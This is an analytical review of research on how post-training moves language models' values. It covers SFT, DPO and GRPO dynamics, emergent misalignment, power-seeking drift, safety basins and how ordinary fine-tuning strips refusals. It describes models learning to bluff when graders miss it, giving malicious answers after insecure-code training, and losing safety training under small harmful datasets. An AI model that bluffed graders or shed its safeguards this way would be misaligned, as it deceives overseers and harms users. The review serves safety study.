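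### Are preferences a good description of values?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a perfectly consistent ranking would leave out much of what people mean by values, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Two doctors might both prefer to tell patients about their mistakes, one because she values honesty and the other because he fears a lawsuit. If a new law rules out lawsuits, his preference changes, although what he cares about doesn't. Their earlier choices wouldn't have revealed their different reasons, because they ranked the options identically.

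Second, Zhi-Xuan argues that some values, such as those of the pyramids and the giant panda, have no common scale, so a utility function would impose a ranking that people don't have. The paper also argues that rationality doesn't require one ranking across every situation, and suggests building tool-like AIs whose preferences are coherent only locally.

Much of this argument is about people and what AI should aim for. We can still ask whether a model's choices return after a disturbance, and formal models of partial rankings can handle options that an agent can't compare. But the argument limits what stable choices prove. A model could keep all its measured preferences through further training while its reasons for them change. The change would show only in a situation where the old and new reasons lead to different choices, as the doctors' different reasons do under the new law.

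### From economics to training

The table translates the main terms of the economic models. A disposition here is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain situations.

| Economic term | Counterpart in training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Habit stock | What earlier training left in the weights | It doesn't wear off by itself |
| Material payoff | The training signal, such as a grade | Developers set it |
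| Observability | What graders can see | Graders respond with a score |
| Newcomer type | A changed disposition | It arises inside the same network |

A network's weights depend on its past training, much as the runner's habit depends on her past running, because each update starts from where the last one ended. The runner loses her habit if she stops running, but the weights stay exactly the same without training, so only further training can undo the effects of earlier training.

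The training signal acts as the payoff because it determines which dispositions grow. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes how this signal might favour some of the developers' intended values over others. A model can learn never to threaten users without becoming less helpful, but one that refuses to assist with unethical schemes may get lower grades, so training pushes against that value. Many different goals could also earn the same grades in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

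Kokotajlo suggests that helpfulness may be easier to train than honesty, because a grader can often tell whether a model finished a task but not whether it told the truth. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a bluff the grader misses and loses 4 for one the grader notices. Bluffing then gains points on average if the grader notices fewer than 20 percent of bluffs. With a better grader, who notices more than 20 percent, it loses points.

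### Where the translation breaks

Selection chooses among many agents, while gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a single network. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the training signal, then adjusts all the weights in the direction that improves that signal.

Suppose a model bluffs in a share q of the cases where it doesn't know the answer, and bluffs earn D more points than honest answers. In a population of networks that always bluff or never do, the replicator equation makes the share of bluffers grow at the rate q(1 − q)D. Now let one network learn from grades on its own answers, with a single score controlling how often it bluffs. In the simplest form of gradient descent, q grows in proportion to

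q²(1 − q)²D

The extra factor appears because changing the score of a rare behaviour barely changes how often it occurs. Selection is about 25 times slower when q is 1 percent than when it is 50 percent, but training on grades is about 640 times slower, so a disposition that a network almost never shows is hard to reinforce this way. Developers can instil such a disposition much more easily by training the network to imitate written examples of bluffing, because q then grows in proportion to q(1 − q)², only about 13 times slower at 1 percent than at 50 percent.

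A single network's dispositions also can't change independently, because they share weights. An update that makes a model bluff less on quizzes might make it more cautious about medical advice, whereas replacing one trader leaves the others unchanged.

Gradient descent's steps are also directed, unlike the random ones that McAvoy and colleagues simulated. In a network with a billion weights, a random step typically makes only about 1/32,000 as much progress as an equally long step in the best direction. Gradient descent therefore finds improvements far faster, but it doesn't test every possible newcomer, as the definition of evolutionary stability requires. Where two dispositions score equally well in training, the gradient doesn't point toward either, and only the random choice of training examples moves the network between them.

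Finally, unlike the payoff from a day's fishing at the lake, a network's grades are set by developers, who can change what earns a high grade if they dislike the result. A disposition that is stable under one training signal may not be stable under the next. Most grades also depend only on the network's own answer, which makes it more like the hermit farmer than the people at the lake. The selection models are a better fit for how developers and customers choose among finished networks.

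### Four predictions

The translation is good enough to suggest what measurements should show if the economic models apply to training:

1. Later training should depend on earlier training. Two networks with different pasts should respond differently to the same new training. If enough of it makes them alike, the past has only caused a delay, as it does for the coffee drinker who always returns to two cups.
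2. Small pushes should fade and large ones should tip. Since weights don't recover by themselves, this needs a test in which training continues after the push without favouring either the old value or the new one. If every push instead leaves a lasting change in proportion to its size, the ground is flat.
3. Dispositions that score alike should drift freely, so repeated training runs should end with different ones. The task preferences that Wang and colleagues measured are a warning against expecting too much drift. For a typical pair of models, the rankings of question types had a correlation of about 0.79, although nobody seems to have trained these tastes on purpose. Shared training text could explain the agreement.
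4. Values that nobody grades should be the least protected, because the training signal doesn't correct them when unrelated training moves them. The exception would be an ungraded value that depends on the same weights as a graded one, which might hold it in place.

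## How far does further training move a language model's values?

After pretraining, a language model usually goes through several more rounds of training, and companies that adopt it may add their own. How far each round moves the model's values depends on the training method as well as the data.

### Three training methods

Suppose a survey question has two answers, A and B, and a share p of the training examples favour A. Let q be the probability that the model answers A.

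Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the model imitate example answers by raising the probability of every token in them. In the simplest case, q changes in proportion to

q(1 − q)(p − q)

The last section's formula for imitation extends to examples that disagree with each other. If a share p of the examples favour answer A, training raises the model's probability of answering A when it is below p and lowers it when it is above p. If 60 percent of the examples favour A, the model ends up answering A 60 percent of the time, whatever probability between 0 and 1 it started with.

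Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better. It raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this round. If training runs until its error is as low as possible, it multiplies the odds of A by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the copy holds the model back. With β at 0.1, a 60 percent share multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that began by answering A half the time would then do so 98 percent of the time, but one that began at 1 percent would reach only 37 percent.

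Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question, scores each one, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If most examples favour A, then A scores higher on average and q, the probability that the model answers A, moves towards 1. But the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers are the same. If it answers A 99 percent of the time and writes eight answers per question, this happens for 92 percent of questions.

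The difference is clearest when the examples split evenly. SFT brings every model to 50 percent, whereas DPO leaves each model where it was and GRPO doesn't move the models consistently in either direction.

### Which stage sets the values?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

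SFT moved these stances quickly. When the smallest Llama trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first 9 percent of training. When it trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, neutral answers rose by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15. Each shift matched the most common stance in the data, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets are mainly used to teach models to follow instructions, so this fits the prediction that training for one purpose moves values that nobody is grading.

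Preference training on two popular datasets changed the models' values much less. Most of the shifts Bhatia and colleagues tabulate are 13 points or smaller. They call the shifts minimal, but that understates the result on climate change, where one method raised support by 27 points.

The better and worse answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, so training on them does little to change the model's stance. To test this explanation, the researchers wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as better. It moved the model only partway towards opposition when the labels were reversed, as we would expect if the frozen copy limits how far the model moves. PPO, an older method that penalises the model for departing from its starting point, barely moved it in either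 direction, although a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. Stances may therefore have survived ordinary preference training because the answers being compared seldom differed in stance.

SFT also matters in much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. Both versions scored similarly on tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas, though the researchers caution that other model families may differ. Choosing the right SFT data is hard, however. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from the data often fails to remove the behaviour from the model.

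### Can more training undo a preference?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the data much more systematically. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers, and wrote 25 rewordings of each training question. They built eleven training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They trained three pretrained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

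The models usually ended up more one-sided than their training data. If 70 percent of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a model that sided with Democrats on 85 percent of questions would have amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The second column of the table shows the average amplification across the three models, three pairs of groups and every uneven mixture that included both groups. The largest possible average is 25 points.

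The third column comes from a different experiment. Liu and colleagues gave models eleven starting preferences, from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then varied the data in the last stage of training to see whether any mixture would bring the models back to an even balance.

| Training path | Average amplification (points) | Starting preferences, out of 11, that no mixture balanced |
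|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice in the second experiment) | 15 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17 | At most 2 for any model |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9 | At most 2 for any model |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 4 for Llama, 5 for Qwen, 8 for OLMo |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 13 | 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen, 0 for OLMo |

Part of the amplification comes from how the researchers recorded the answers. They kept only the most likely one, so a model that gave A a probability of 60 percent counted as always answering A. When they used the full probabilities, the amplification shrank, especially after SFT, but some remained. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions the training data didn't cover, opinions still moved in the direction of the data, but by less.

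A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed every starting preference. All eleven versions of each model crossed the point of even balance when between 40 and 60 percent of the new data was Democratic. This matches the simple formula, in which the mixture in the data is the only attractor and an earlier preference has no lasting effect.

Models trained with DPO kept much more of their earlier preferences. Balanced data left them close to where they began, and the most one-sided models needed data with a clear majority for the other side to reach an even balance. The DPO formula roughly predicts the size of that majority. For a model that gives the Democratic answer 1 percent of the time, it predicts that the data must be 61 percent Democratic. Two models with different pasts can therefore receive the same DPO training and keep different opinions, as history dependence predicts. But balanced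 DPO doesn't pull a model back towards its old preference either, so it doesn't create a basin around that preference.

When the training path included GRPO, sometimes no mixture could balance the model. This looks like a basin with steep walls, but the model may instead be moving too slowly to notice, because a very one-sided model gives such uniform answers. Liu and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, and a much longer run might have moved the models that seemed stuck.

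### Same answers, different pasts

Even when two models give the same answers, their histories can affect how they respond to attempts to change those answers. Liu and colleagues tried to push models towards the opposing group's answers in five ways. They cited the opposing answer in the prompt, ordered the model to give it, steered the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), scaled down the weight changes from the last training stage, or fine-tuned the model on the opposing answers.

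The flip rate is the share of answers matching the model's preferred group that switched to the other group's answer. The table covers Llama models that all favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training.

| Preference after the first stage | Cited answer | Order | Steering | Last update scaled down | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14% | 54% | 37% | 8% | 41% |
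| Democratic | 2% | 11% | 7% | 6% | 28% |
| Republican | 5% | 6% | 7% | 57% | 83% |

The models that had once favoured Republicans but ended up favouring Democrats were about as hard to sway with a prompt as those that had always favoured Democrats. But further fine-tuning flipped 83 percent of their answers, compared with 28 percent for the models that had always favoured Democrats. The results for models that ended up favouring Republicans are similar but less pronounced.

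So a model's current answers don't fully describe its state. The earlier preference still affected how the weights responded to training, even though the answers no longer showed it.

Preferences can also spread through data that has nothing to do with opinions. In one experiment, researchers had models with opposite political leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as those of the models whose answers they were trained on.

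### Do models spring back towards their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models tend to return towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back close to its earlier behaviour with far less data than it took to change that behaviour.

Their argument uses the link between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes to store. A token with a probability of 1/2 needs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 needs three. Suppose a model is trained on a huge pretraining set and a small alignment set (examples of the behaviour its developers want), and then on a little unrelated data. According to their theorem, the model gets worse at compressing both earlier sets, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes.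 If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, compression of the alignment set deteriorates about 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining set.

Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring joined to a soft one. The same force stretches both, but nearly all the movement comes from the soft spring, which stands for alignment. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Developers train on them in sequence, so the theorem doesn't directly show that a fine-tuned model will return to its pretrained behaviour.

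In the first of two kinds of experiment, they saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721, for example). This isn't strong evidence of a pull towards earlier behaviour, because the error also depends on how predictable the outputs are, and earlier versions may have written more predictable text.

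In the second experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had received more examples in the first round lost the trained behaviour faster, then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round trained the models towards the opposite behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also revert to their earlier behaviour on neutral data.

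Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to testing whether models are pulled back toward their earlier behaviour. They trained models to answer safely, then trained them further on Alpaca's ordinary tasks, and the models still became less safe. Safety declined faster when the safe examples had all followed one template than when they varied. These results support the idea of a pull back, but every model had trained on Alpaca before the experiment began, so returning to Alpaca may have restored the earlier behaviour directly.

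They also found that the return works in both directions, since models trained to misbehave went back to normal within a few steps of training on harmless data. We would expect this if supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards whatever its latest examples contain, but a special pull towards unsafe pretraining can't explain it.

Reversing a learned behaviour doesn't remove every effect of the training that produced it. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then trained them towards it again. Models that had more training the first time relearned the behaviour faster. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this difference, since the models had returned to about the same score. The difference is consistent with the high flip rates of models that had changed sides.

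Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on 3,000 ordinary instructions chosen in different ways. The most damaging instructions called for the largest changes to the weights, often because the expected answer was one word and the model normally wrote paragraphs. After training on these, the Qwen model complied with 18 percent of harmful requests, compared with 2 percent before any fine-tuning and 6 percent after training on examples that called for more moderate changes.

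The damaging examples also left the models closer to their pretrained versions than the moderate ones did. On a measure where 0 means identical behaviour, Qwen's distance was 0.14 after the damaging examples and 0.18 after the moderate ones, and Llama's was 0.51 and 0.68. But Bach and colleagues don't give the distance before fine-tuning alongside these figures, so we can't tell from them whether either set of examples moved a model back towards its pretrained version. Harmless training seems to erode safety, as we would expect of a value that training neither rewards nor penalises, but the evidence that it pulls a model back to its pretrained values is weaker.

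### When narrow training has broad effects

Training on data that is harmful in one narrow way can change a model's behavior more broadly. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, and some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model built for coding. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when insecure code came with an educational purpose. Neither learning to code nor the security holes alone can explain the effect, so the intentions that the examples imply the assistant has seem to matter too.

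Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in reasoning models trained with rewards and in models that had no safety training. The second result is hard to reconcile with the view that harmful data only removes the effects of safety training.

The size of the effect varies enormously:

- Nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.68 percent of the time, compared with 0.07 percent before, in a study by Dickson.
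- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the narrow task first, so stopping early avoided most of the harm.
- In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5 percent of the harmful examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60 percent, while another selection of the same size produced only 20 percent.

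The last result suggests that there is no single critical amount of bad data, since the same amount can have very different effects. Low rates of misalignment also need to be compared with the rates that harmless data produces. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on crude but harmless preferences about bodily functions made 4.5 percent of a model's coherent answers misaligned, similar to the 4 percent that another study found after training on malicious code. Some of what looks like a spread of bad values may therefore be a general effect of strange training data.

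Restoring good behaviour usually takes little training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and their co-authors needed only a few hundred harmless examples, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a recovery after 40. The second study also found that the result depended heavily on the kind of data and that a repaired model could become misaligned again.

Fast recovery suggests that these models hadn't settled into a deep basin of bad values. But they recovered through training on harmless examples, so the result doesn't show that they would have recovered by themselves.

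The recovery can also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In the standard test, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. But when the prompt resembled the original coding data, it still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

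### A threshold in the answers but not in the weights

If a model's values sit in a basin, a little harmful training data should do no lasting damage, and a lot should push them out of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured the effect of amounts in between. Kaplan fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of correct answers he replaced with subtly harmful ones. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same.

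He then tested whether the models would decline chances to gain more resources or influence than a task needed. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers compared with the model trained only on correct advice. Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same weights with this reasoning turned on and off.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
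|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0 | −1 | −1 | −9 | −12 |
| Reasoning off | −5 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −43 |

With reasoning on, the model seems to resist harmful data until that data's share of the training set passes a threshold somewhere between 75 and 90 percent. With reasoning off, there is no threshold, and the answers shift steadily as the share rises. Harmful medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75 percent of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2 percent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with reasoning off.

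Readings of the model's internal activations also changed steadily. At a 75 percent share, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71 percent of the way to its value in the fully harmful model. Training on correct advice alone moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, so these readings aren't very specific. But Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, also shifted substantially at 75 percent, by 19 points. The simplest interpretation is that training changed Qwen's weights gradually and that reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers.

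A little reasoning was enough to prevent most of the shift. In a separate run, the 75 percent model shifted by 21 points without reasoning, but by only 5 after reasoning for at most 256 tokens. A row of meaningless dots also seemed to reduce the shift, though much less reliably. Kaplan suggests that the medical examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the influence of the model's original safety training.

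Kaplan considers a third explanation, that reasoning makes misaligned answers so rare in all the models that differences between them have little room to show. A rough calculation suggests this could hide much of the change, but not all of it. With reasoning off, the rate of misaligned answers rises from 12 to 43 percent at the 75 percent share. With reasoning on, the rate starts at 3 percent, and the same change in the model's underlying scores would raise it to about 16 percent. That would reduce the shift from 30 points to 12, but Kaplan observed a shift of about 1.

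An apparent threshold can therefore come from how a model turns its dispositions into answers, even when the dispositions change smoothly. Testing a model in only one setting could make a steady drift look like a stable basin with a sharp edge. A developer who tested a model only with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, would discover the difference when the model was in use.

A test of power-seeking alone would have missed another change in the correct-advice models. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training only on good medical advice, though the model became no more likely to seek power. Kaplan hadn't planned this comparison, but it fits the prediction that training leaves the values it doesn't grade vulnerable to change, and suggests that some are much more vulnerable than others.

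There is less evidence that values vary arbitrarily between training runs. When Kaplan repeated some of the fine-tuning with a different random seed, the models behaved the same within the margin of error, although some internal measurements differed by about a fifth of the full shift. This is a weak test because both runs started from the same weights and used the same data.

Even a real jump between 75 and 90 percent harmful data would not have established tipping, because these models had no further training after the harmful advice. Testing for tipping would require training the 75 and 90 percent models further on neutral data, then checking, with reasoning both on and off, whether one returns to its original behavior while the other does not.

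## Is there a safe region of weights around an aligned model, and how does training leave it?

Kaplan's models showed a threshold in their answers while their weights seemed to change steadily. Researchers can also look for the edge of a safe region of weights by changing the weights directly, without training, and then asking the model for harmful things.

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took four open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and changed their weights in steps along a random direction. A random direction is a list of random changes, one for each weight. A step of 0.1 changed each layer by a tenth of its overall size. After each step they made 80 harmful requests and recorded the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse.

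When Peng and colleagues changed the weights slightly, the rate stayed near its original level whichever random direction they chose. Beyond a certain distance, it rose almost in a single step. They named the safe region the "safety basin". The models' scores on maths, history and policy questions were highest at the original weights and instead declined gradually. Models past the edge of the basin had lost their refusals but still wrote fluently.

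### The VISAGE score

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined the VISAGE score as the average of

100 − attack success rate (in percent)

over changes between −0.5 and 0.5, along three random directions. Suppose a model refuses everything within 0.2 of its original weights and complies with 90 percent of requests beyond that. Two fifths of the range then scores 100 and the rest scores 10, for an average of 46.

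Read literally, the published VISAGE formula leaves out any altered model that complies with every request. If the model in the example complied with 100 percent of requests beyond the edge instead of 90, its score would, oddly, rise from 46 to 100. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as a measure of the basin's average depth and leave measures of its width to future work.

The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that developers place before a conversation. One version of Mistral scored 74 with its default prompt and 21 without it. The safe region therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and an operator can shrink it by deleting the prompt, without changing any weights.

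Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73, although both refused nearly everything before any change to their weights. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85 percent of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89 percent. The model with the higher score was safer, but a 12-point lead made little difference. Adding safe examples helped far more. When Llama 2 trained on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, it stayed inside the safe region and complied with only 0.2 percent of requests.

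### Tolerance without a pull

The safety basin resembles the flat table of neutrally stable values, because nothing pulls an altered model back to its original weights. But the basin has an edge, and enough small changes in one direction will take the model over it.

Alignment training doesn't necessarily leave a model at the safest point in the safe region around it. Without a system prompt, Vicuna was less safe than some copies with slightly altered weights.

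### Why random changes are a weak test

A random step spreads its changes over all the weights, while safety seems to depend on a few particular directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that if safety depends on d of n directions, a random step has on average only d/n of its squared length along them. With 7 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that is one part in 70 million. If the other directions don't affect safety at all, a random step has to be about 8,400 times as long as a step along the sensitive directions to do the same damage.

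A wide safety basin along random directions is weak evidence of what a step in a deliberately chosen direction would do. When Peng and colleagues tried to plot a model's path during harmful training, the path was nearly perpendicular to any random direction, so they had to use the straight line from the original model to the trained one. Each pass through the harmful data moved the model further along that line until it left the safe region.

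Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared the alignment direction, which runs from the pretrained weights to the aligned ones, with the direction in which harmful training moves a model. Llama 2 tolerated a change about 13 times as large along the alignment direction as along the harmful one. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and about 67 for Gemma-2. Yang and colleagues call the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

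### How harmless training finds the weak directions

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on maths can erode its safety because the path training takes through weight space curves. The model's safety depends on a few directions in that space, and maths training has no obvious reason to move the weights along them. If the path started perpendicular to those directions and stayed straight, safety would survive, but a curved path can turn towards them.

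An invented example with two weights shows how. Suppose x controls how directly a model answers maths questions and y controls how readily it complies with any request. Both start at 0, and training changes them at these rates:

rate of x = 1 + cy

rate of y = cx

At the start, y doesn't move at all, so a developer who checked the first step would see no danger. But x grows at a rate of about 1, so after a time t it is about t. By then y is growing at a rate of about ct. Adding up this growth gives

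y ≈ ct²/2

This is the formula for the distance a car covers when it accelerates steadily from rest. Now suppose that the model's original safety is at its best when y is 0, and that moving y away from 0 causes a loss of λy²/2, where λ measures how sharply safety curves. Substituting for y gives

safety loss ≈ λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time makes y four times as large and the loss 16 times as large. With c at 0.1 and λ at 100, the loss is about 0.125 at time 1, 2 at time 2 and 10 at time 3. Someone who checked the loss only occasionally would see almost no change and then a collapse, even though the loss grew smoothly and the model never crossed the edge of a safe region.

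Springer and colleagues prove a general version for models that meet what they call the alignment instability condition. It has three parts:

1. Safety depends mainly on a few sharply curved directions.
2. Fine-tuning starts out nearly perpendicular to them.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss (the error that training reduces) bends the path into them. In the example, c does this.

### When the law applies

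The loss of alignment that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only for models that meet all three parts of the condition. If c is zero, y never moves. The researchers couldn't measure the third part in real models because it takes too much computation, so nobody knows how often it holds.

The law also describes only the beginning of training, and it assumes that training goes exactly downhill in tiny steps, while real training takes larger, noisier ones. If the first step isn't quite perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the loss initially grows as t², and the t⁴ term becomes the larger one only later.

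The proof also has a gap. It shows that the loss is at least a term in t⁴ minus an error that can be as large as a multiple of t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so this bound alone doesn't guarantee any loss. The two-weight example avoids the problem because its safety loss depends only on y. A real model's loss may have other terms, and a complete proof would have to control them.

The experiments support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues measured sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which shows how much a model's answers change when its weights move slightly in a given direction. A few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity, as the first part of the condition requires. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen and Llama, on seven datasets and had another model rate their replies to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training all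 the weights on 100 school maths problems raised Qwen's rating from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38.

They also gave each model an overlap score, which estimates how far it had moved along its sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score was mostly higher for the datasets that did more damage. It showed no clear relation to damage under LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The score is calculated from a finished model's weight changes, so it can't warn anyone of damage before training.

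Two of the LoRA results count against the claim that training inevitably weakens alignment. Llama's rating was 1.10 after training on either maths problems or dialogue summaries, no worse than before. The researchers didn't rate the models during training, so the experiments don't test whether the loss grows as t⁴.

### Does training erase safety or disconnect it?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that safety depends on few directions but disagree that alignment makes them sharp. They gave Llama 3.1 extra safety training and found that its largest safety curvature fell about a hundredfold in most layers. When they then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions, the middle layers became flatter still, but curvature in part of the last layer rose 11-fold. That curvature rose only 1.2-fold in a comparison that used science questions instead of harmful requests.

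Lower curvature doesn't offer much protection if the quartic law holds. With a hundredfold reduction in λ, the same loss takes only about 3.2 times as long to occur, since 3.2 is roughly the fourth root of 100.

The measurement may also partly reflect how confidently the model refuses. Guo and colleagues computed curvature from refusals in the safety training data. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, this measure shrinks with the square of the probability of complying, so reducing that probability from 10 to 1 percent would cut the measure a hundredfold. The later rise in the last layer could therefore be a result of lost refusals as well as a cause.

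Before fine-tuning, two versions of Llama with extra safety training refused every request in the test. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the version that had trained on 256 safety examples complied with 86 percent of requests, and the one that had trained on about 10,000 complied with 60 percent. Fine-tuning also reduced general ability, by more than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call the loss mild. The second version's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63 to 47 percent, where guessing would earn about 25.

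Choosing the examples carefully didn't prevent the collapse. Some researchers blame a few examples whose gradients (the weight changes that training on them would make) conflict with safety. Even when Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples with the least conflict, every version of Llama they tested complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

Their explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests, but this recognition no longer leads to a refusal. They call the link between the two "routing". To support this, they translated the model's internal state at each layer into the words it favoured. After fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength in the later layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended up stronger.

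They also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one just as it began its reply. Copying the state after the last layer restored 97 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because hardly any computation remains after that layer and copying its state is close to copying the answer itself. Copying states from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the difference between the models arises late in the network.

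Recovery took very little training. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model from scratch to recognise every kind of harmful request, so the quick recovery is good evidence that most of this knowledge survived the fine-tuning. Just starting each reply with "I'm sorry" also cut the first model's compliance from 86 to 35 percent and the second's from 60 to 2 percent. This is weaker evidence, since a reply that begins with an apology will probably turn into a refusal even when the request is harmless.

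If this is right, a model can leave the safe region without losing much of what made it safe.

### Keeping training inside the region

The simplest precaution is to restrict how training can move the weights. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary training of all the weights with LoRA and with ASAM, a method that steers training towards flat regions. The table shows how many harmful requests Llama complied with after each kind of training, when it had started with the larger set of safety examples.

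| Training method | After 100 ordinary examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 60% | 68% |
| ASAM | 42% | 49% |
| LoRA | 11% | 31% |

LoRA gave real protection, but it wore off as training continued.

Another approach is to freeze the weights that matter for safety. This works poorly if a sensitive direction combines many weights, such as raising one while lowering another, because training can still move the model along it by changing the unfrozen weights. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) therefore change the coordinates before freezing anything. They record a model's activations while it processes harmful requests and refusals, and use the main patterns to define new directions for the weights. Then they freeze the 10% of the new coordinates that most affect refusals.

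Fine-tuning Llama 2 with nothing frozen led to an average harmfulness of 54 percent across four kinds of attack. Freezing half of the original weights reduced this to 18 percent, and freezing a tenth of the new coordinates reduced it to 15 percent. Kim and colleagues choose the coordinates before training, so if the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, as Springer and colleagues expect, a long enough run could leave the wrong directions frozen.

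Yang and colleagues add to the training loss a penalty that grows with the square of any movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, which the safety basin does not do, but only while the penalty is part of training.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to sort news stories, using 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Penalising weight changes perpendicular to the alignment direction reduced unsafe answers from 17.6 to 4 percent without lowering accuracy. On maths, it reduced them from 56 to 14 percent. But in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, including the random ones that Peng and colleagues found harmless. The penalty therefore limits almost all movement, and some of the benefit may come from keeping the model close to where it started. The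 method also needs the pretrained weights, which some developers don't release. A version that uses harmful examples instead protected the model less well.

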